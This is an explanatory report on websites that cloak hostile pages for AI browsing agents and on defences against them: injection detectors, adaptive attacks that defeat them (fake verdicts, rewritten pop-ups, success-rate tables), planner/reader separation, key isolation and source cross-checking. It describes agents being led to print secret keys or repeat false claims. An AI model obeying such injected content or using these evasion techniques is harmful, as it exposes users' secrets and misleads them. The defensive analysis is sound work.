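On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare set out a broader approach in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the post announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition that will take proposals to standards bodies, but does not name its members. The post focuses on agents that run on remote computers and treats those on a user's own device separately.

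The post's main principle is that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent acts between them. Cloudflare customers can now see which agents visit, block some of them only on pages with advertisements, and use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent.

These tools address a weakness of Web Bot Auth, but they mainly protect sites from agents and their users. A site that quotes an agent a false price arguably violates Cloudflare's principle, since it would not have quoted that price to the user directly. None of the three tools would let the agent detect that the price was false.

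An identifier for each user could make cloaking more precise. A site that recognised the same person's agent on every visit could learn what that person was willing to pay and raise the price to match. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that different services could use such identifiers to link a person's activities. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. No single company needs to know all of that, but several could work it out by combining what they know.

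Flanagan also points out that a service can check whether an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave that permission. Cloudflare has similarly proposed anonymous credentials, which would let sites limit abuse by individual users without learning who they are. The site would still know that its visitor was an agent.

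## Limiting what a cloaked page can do

An agent that signs its requests cannot hide, and a site may recognise a disguised agent without the developer noticing. The developer can therefore plan for the worst case, in which the site has recognised the agent and sent it a hostile page, and try to limit the damage.

A hostile page can misdirect an agent with instructions, as when Zychlinski's test site got a coding agent to print a secret key. It can also contain false statements that the agent passes on to its user, as when Atlas repeated SPLX's invented story about a designer. Most published defences deal only with instructions.

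### Detectors that screen the page

A prompt-injection detector is a model that checks a page for instructions aimed at the agent. It reads the same copy of the page that the agent receives, so cloaking does not hide the attack from it as it can from a security crawler.

Zychlinski also suggests a simpler filter that removes HTML tags and hidden elements before the model reads the page. The filter would not have stopped the attack on the test site, where the demand for the key was in visible text.

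*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs in parallel with the agent. Both receive the page's text and a screenshot. The detector takes two to three seconds, less than the agent needs to choose its next action, so it adds no delay. If it flags the page, the user has to approve the action or the task ends. In one test, pop-ups with malicious instructions succeeded against the agent Browser Use 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the website. A warning in the agent's instructions made little difference, but the detector reduced the rate to 0% to 2%.

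Many of the same researchers then built a successor, WARD (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They trained it on about 177,000 examples from 719 websites and simulated platforms, then on attacks aimed at the detector itself. Finally, another model repeatedly rewrote failed attacks, and the researchers retrained WARD on the versions that got past it. WARD caught every attack in four benchmarks it had not been trained on, and raised false alarms on about 0.25% of an agent's steps through harmless tasks.

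Researchers created these attacks, but *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects real ones from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Its benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of which contain an injection found on a live website. The pages in each pair differ only in the injection, so a detector cannot score well just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. The dataset does not record whether human visitors received the same text, so some injections may have come from cloaked pages.

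The researchers trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on these pairs. On HTML pages, it caught about 98% of injections and flagged 1.35% of harmless pages. On markdown, the format that *TIME* sends to AI crawlers, it flagged 7.4% of harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models, but flagged about 14% of harmless pages.

Even a false positive rate of 1.35% produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, then out of 100,000 pages the detector would catch 98 of the 100 injections and flag about 1,350 harmless pages, or about 14 false alarms for every injection it caught.

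The same study supports using a separate detector instead of relying on the agent to notice attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page when its only job was to look for attacks.

### Attacks that adapt to the detector

A detector's score against a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how well it will stop an attacker who can keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). They used automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers to revise their attacks until they worked.

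WebAgentGuard has a similar weakness. Its developers tested it against one fixed instruction to report the page as harmless, and it performed well. In the WARD study, Cao and colleagues instead used a fake verdict written in the detector's own output format. When they planted it in the HTML of their test pages, the larger version of WebAgentGuard caught only 23% of attacks, down from 85%. WARD, which had been trained on attacks of this kind, still caught them all.

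WARD did much worse in a November 2026 benchmark. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added pop-ups to copies of ten real websites. The pop-ups looked ordinary, with messages such as "Your session has expired", but their buttons led to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a malicious download. The screen did not show the destination.

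The researchers first used the same pop-ups against every defence. They then had a language model rewrite each pop-up up to nine times, using a description of the defence and the defence's response to each attempt. The table shows how often each of two agents completed the harmful action. Both agents received screenshots, and one also received a list of the page's clickable elements.

| Defence | Page elements, fixed attack (%) | Page elements, adapted attack (%) | Screenshots only, fixed attack (%) | Screenshots only, adapted attack (%) |
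|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | – | 92.0 | – |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard, which analyses screenshots | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the task | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the agent's prompt | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |

Across all the defences tested, adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. SnapGuard had looked strong only because the original pages happened to trigger its check of image complexity.

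WARD failed even against the fixed pop-ups, so the attacker did not need to adapt. It probably failed because a request to sign in again is normal on the web, and the harm came from where the button led. The researchers retrained WARD on their attack pages, which reduced the fixed attack's success to zero. But the retrained version also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for the agent that used only screenshots and 77% for the other agent, up from about 1%.

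Both agents ran on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and most of the pop-ups worked on it when it had no defence. Stronger models do better, but repeated attempts also succeed against them. *BrowseSafe++* gave an attacking model up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, with feedback after every failure. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, and others to make it do something, such as send a message.

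| Agent | Original injection succeeded (%) | Adapted attack succeeded (%) | Adapted, to change the answer (%) | Adapted, to cause an action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4 | 84.2 | 91.3 | 66.7 |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 95% of the original malicious pages, but the adapted attacks still succeeded on 84% of tasks. It raised the attacker's average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed on harmless pages from 98% to 91%. The adaptive test did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may be more resistant to this kind of attacker.

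A cloaker is well placed to make these attempts. Anyone who can subscribe to an agent can send it to a private test site and revise the page until the attack works. The cloaker also controls the whole page, whereas the attacker in the pop-up benchmark controlled only part of one.

None of these studies tested its detector on Zychlinski's page. A detector might well catch the original version, which contained a shell command for printing a secret. But real documentation often asks developers to set up a key before using an API, so an attacker could rewrite the demand as an ordinary setup step. A detector that misses that version would not stop the agent from running the command.

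### Separating the planner from the reader

Another approach is to accept that a page may fool the model that reads it, and prevent that model from choosing the agent's actions. Zychlinski recommends such a design. The best-known example is CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which combines a planner that never receives untrusted content with a reader that receives it but cannot change the plan (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026).

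Suppose a user asks such an agent to look up how a programming interface lists customers and write a script that does this. The agent would work roughly as follows:

1. The planner receives only the user's request. It writes a short program: fetch the documentation, have the reader extract the web address and settings for the customer list, put them into a script, and save the script.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and fetches the page. The site recognises the agent and sends the cloaked version, which demands the secret key.
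3. The reader processes the page. It can return text to the interpreter but has no access to a shell or to the user's files.
4. The interpreter inserts the reader's text into the script and saves it.

Zychlinski's attack stops at the third step. Even if the page completely convinces the reader that it has to print the key, the reader cannot run the command. The planner's program has no step that does, and rewording the page cannot add one. The main advantage of this protection over a detector is that it does not depend on anyone recognising the attack.

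The attack could still succeed if the planner's program allowed for authentication with a rule such as "if the documentation requires a key, send the one stored on this computer". The false page would then trigger a step that the planner had written. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their examples, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

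An attacker could also supply false data. If the page gives the attacker's own web address as the API's, the reader will extract it and the interpreter will put it in the script. The agent reveals nothing at that point, but when the user later runs the script with the real key, the key goes to the attacker. CaMeL can restrict where each piece of data may go. A rule allowing the key to be sent only to the genuine service would prevent this attack if it also covered the finished script.

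Some tasks also require the agent to take instructions from a page. If the user asks it to follow a site's installation guide, the planner cannot write the steps in advance because it has not read the guide. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a basic limitation of such designs.

### What separation costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, but completed somewhat fewer tasks, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use well-defined tools such as email and calendars. The simpler defences included removing tools that a task did not need and marking untrusted text.

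Browser use is much harder to plan in advance, because the planner must allow for cookie notices, failed clicks and unexpected pages without seeing any of them. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, the average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without this protection.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that largely avoids this drawback by planning one action at a time. The system covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders, and the planner works from what remains. Before the system reads any covered text, the planner must specify what information it needs and how the agent may use it. For example, a customer review may supply the words to paste into a form, but it cannot change which field they go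 into. The researchers ran 400 harmless web tasks five times with each of three leading models. The system completed 53.6% of them, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent and 13.2% for a version of CaMeL that operates a browser.

However, this design assumes that the site's own menus, labels and buttons are trustworthy, and that attacks come from reviews, messages or advertisements. On a cloaked site, the operator is the attacker and would put the demand for a key in the part of the page that the planner is allowed to read. Hiding the whole page would leave the planner with no labels or buttons to work with. The 53.6% therefore shows how much the protection hinders the agent on honest sites, and the researchers did not test the protection under attack.

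### Limiting secrets and permissions

The simplest way to stop Zychlinski's attack is to keep the key out of the agent's reach. If a developer runs the agent in an isolated environment where `PRIVATE_API_KEY` is not set, the command prints an empty line. The attack then fails even if the page gets past the detector and fools the model, however the page is worded.

This is harder when the agent needs the key for its work. The developer can then keep the key in a separate program that adds it only to requests for the genuine service. The agent can use the key without reading it, so it cannot reveal it. The attacker could still misuse the service through the agent, for example by having it delete records, so the key should allow only what the task requires.

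Other limits apply to the agent's actions. *Secure-CUA* mentions three systems that enforce such limits: Progent restricts which tools an agent may call, CeLLMate restricts its web requests, and Prismata applies rules to the elements of a page. Allowing a coding agent to contact only a few approved addresses would not prevent it from printing the key, but could stop it from sending the key to the attacker. The rule has to cover every way the agent can send data out, including through the web addresses it opens.

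An agent can also ask its user before doing anything risky. This might have stopped the original attack, but cloaking makes the request harder for the user to judge. If they open the documentation to find out why the agent needs the key, they get the harmless version, which does not mention the key. The agent should therefore show the user the passage that prompted the action, taken from the copy of the page it received.

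Frequent approval requests are a burden, and people may start accepting them without reading. Software can do some of the checking, but it also makes mistakes. In 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages in the pop-up benchmark, DeAction interrupted the agent that had the list of page elements. It was better at stopping the agent from granting permissions than from typing a password, perhaps because signing in is a plausible part of many tasks.

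An attacker can adapt to these limits by asking only for what they allow. A shopping agent has to be able to send its user's address and card details to a shop, so a dishonest shop may be able to defraud the user without the agent breaking a rule. A spending limit would cap the loss, but it would not help the agent detect that the product is fake.

### Why these defences do not stop false content

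The defences described so far control what an agent does, but repeating what a page says, even when it is false, is often part of the task the user set. If someone asks a CaMeL-style agent to summarise the website of SPLX's fictional designer, the planner writes a program that fetches the page, has the reader summarise it, and shows the user the result. The reader receives the cloaked page and accurately summarises its false account of the designer's failures. The agent has followed its plan, used no secret and taken no forbidden action, but it has still misled the user.

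A detector may not help either, because the page can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. It can make a false claim, such as "This product was recalled in March", that looks the same as a true one.

*BrowseSafe++* reports a similar gap. Adapted attacks changed Claude Sonnet 5's answer on 41% of the relevant tasks but caused an unwanted action on only 8%. These attacks used injected instructions, so the figures do not measure how often a false statement alone would change a model's answer. They suggest, however, that a model's caution about actions does not extend to its answers.

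### Sites that state how they want AI to describe them

Some text falls between an instruction and a claim, such as requests in llms.txt files about how AI systems should portray a company. These requests can influence models' answers. Chen, Chen and Karray also tested whether a common defence, a system prompt that marks retrieved content as untrusted data, would remove this influence.

The researchers collected 66 such requests and had a language model write 118 questions, each with an answer that one of the requests could affect. Six open models answered each question twice, once with the request in the file and once without it. Another model judged whether each answer followed the request, without being told whether the request had been in the file.

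| System prompt | Answers that matched, request removed (%) | Answers that matched, request present (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 | 56.9 | 6.9 |
| Marks retrieved text as untrusted | 46.8 | 53.5 | 6.7 |

The warning made the models slightly less likely to give the site's target answer whether or not the request was present, so the request's own effect hardly changed. With the warning, the 95% interval for that effect runs from 2.8 to 11.2 points, so the warning may have slightly weakened or strengthened the request's influence, but there is no sign that it removed it.

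This may be because many of the requests look like useful information. A company's description of itself is relevant to a question about the company, and a model can't answer without using untrusted text. The effect was modest, and it would probably be smaller across all the questions people ask, because the requests could influence the answers to the questions tested. Larger commercial models may respond differently.

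Chen, Chen and Karray recommend that AI search services report a site's requests to users instead of expecting the model to ignore them. A user told that a company asks AI systems to recommend its premium plan could then take this into account. This works only when a site makes its request openly, since a cloaked page can present the same preference as a fact.

### Checking claims against other sources

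An agent can check a claim against a source that the site's operator does not control. This can catch falsehoods that comparing two copies of the page would miss, such as those the site shows to everyone.

With Zychlinski's test site, for example, the agent could have looked for the software's code or an official package listing, and checked whether reading the documentation really required a key. Facts that other organisations record independently, such as a product recall or a company's registration, suit this kind of check. But a shop's current price or the number of rooms left in a hotel may exist only on the site itself.

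The other sources also have to be independent. An attacker can set up several websites that repeat the same claim and cloak all of them, so the agent should count separate publishers instead of pages. Honest sites often copy each other, and ten articles based on one press release provide little more evidence than the release. Some sites discourage agents from checking other sources. Chen, Chen and Karray found llms.txt files that contain instructions for models to prefer the site's own pages over third-party sources, and two documentation sites whose markdown versions include a statement that the page overrides what the model remembers from its training.

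An out-of-date source may contradict a true claim, so disagreement between sources does not prove that a claim is false. Suppose that 2% of the claims an agent reads are false, and that other sources contradict 70% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the agent would catch 14 of the 20 false ones and wrongly question 49 true ones. A new discovery or a news exclusive may have no second source, so an agent that discarded every unconfirmed claim would also lose valuable information.

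The published studies of agent-targeted cloaking do not measure how well this kind of checking works or how much extra work it takes, but a rough calculation shows why an agent cannot check everything. If an answer contains ten claims and the agent checks each against two other pages, it has to search for and read 20 pages. If a fifth of the sites refuse the agent, it will need about 25 attempts. Comparing two copies of the original page takes only two extra requests. Searching for other pages also reveals the user's interests to more companies, which matters if the question is about an illness or a job application.

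An agent can save effort by checking only the claims that matter most to the user's decision, especially before a payment or another step that is hard to reverse. For other claims, it can name the source. "The shop's website gives the price as €120" is accurate even if the shop shows people a price of €100, and it gives a user who is about to pay more reason to check the price in their own browser than "The price is €120" would.
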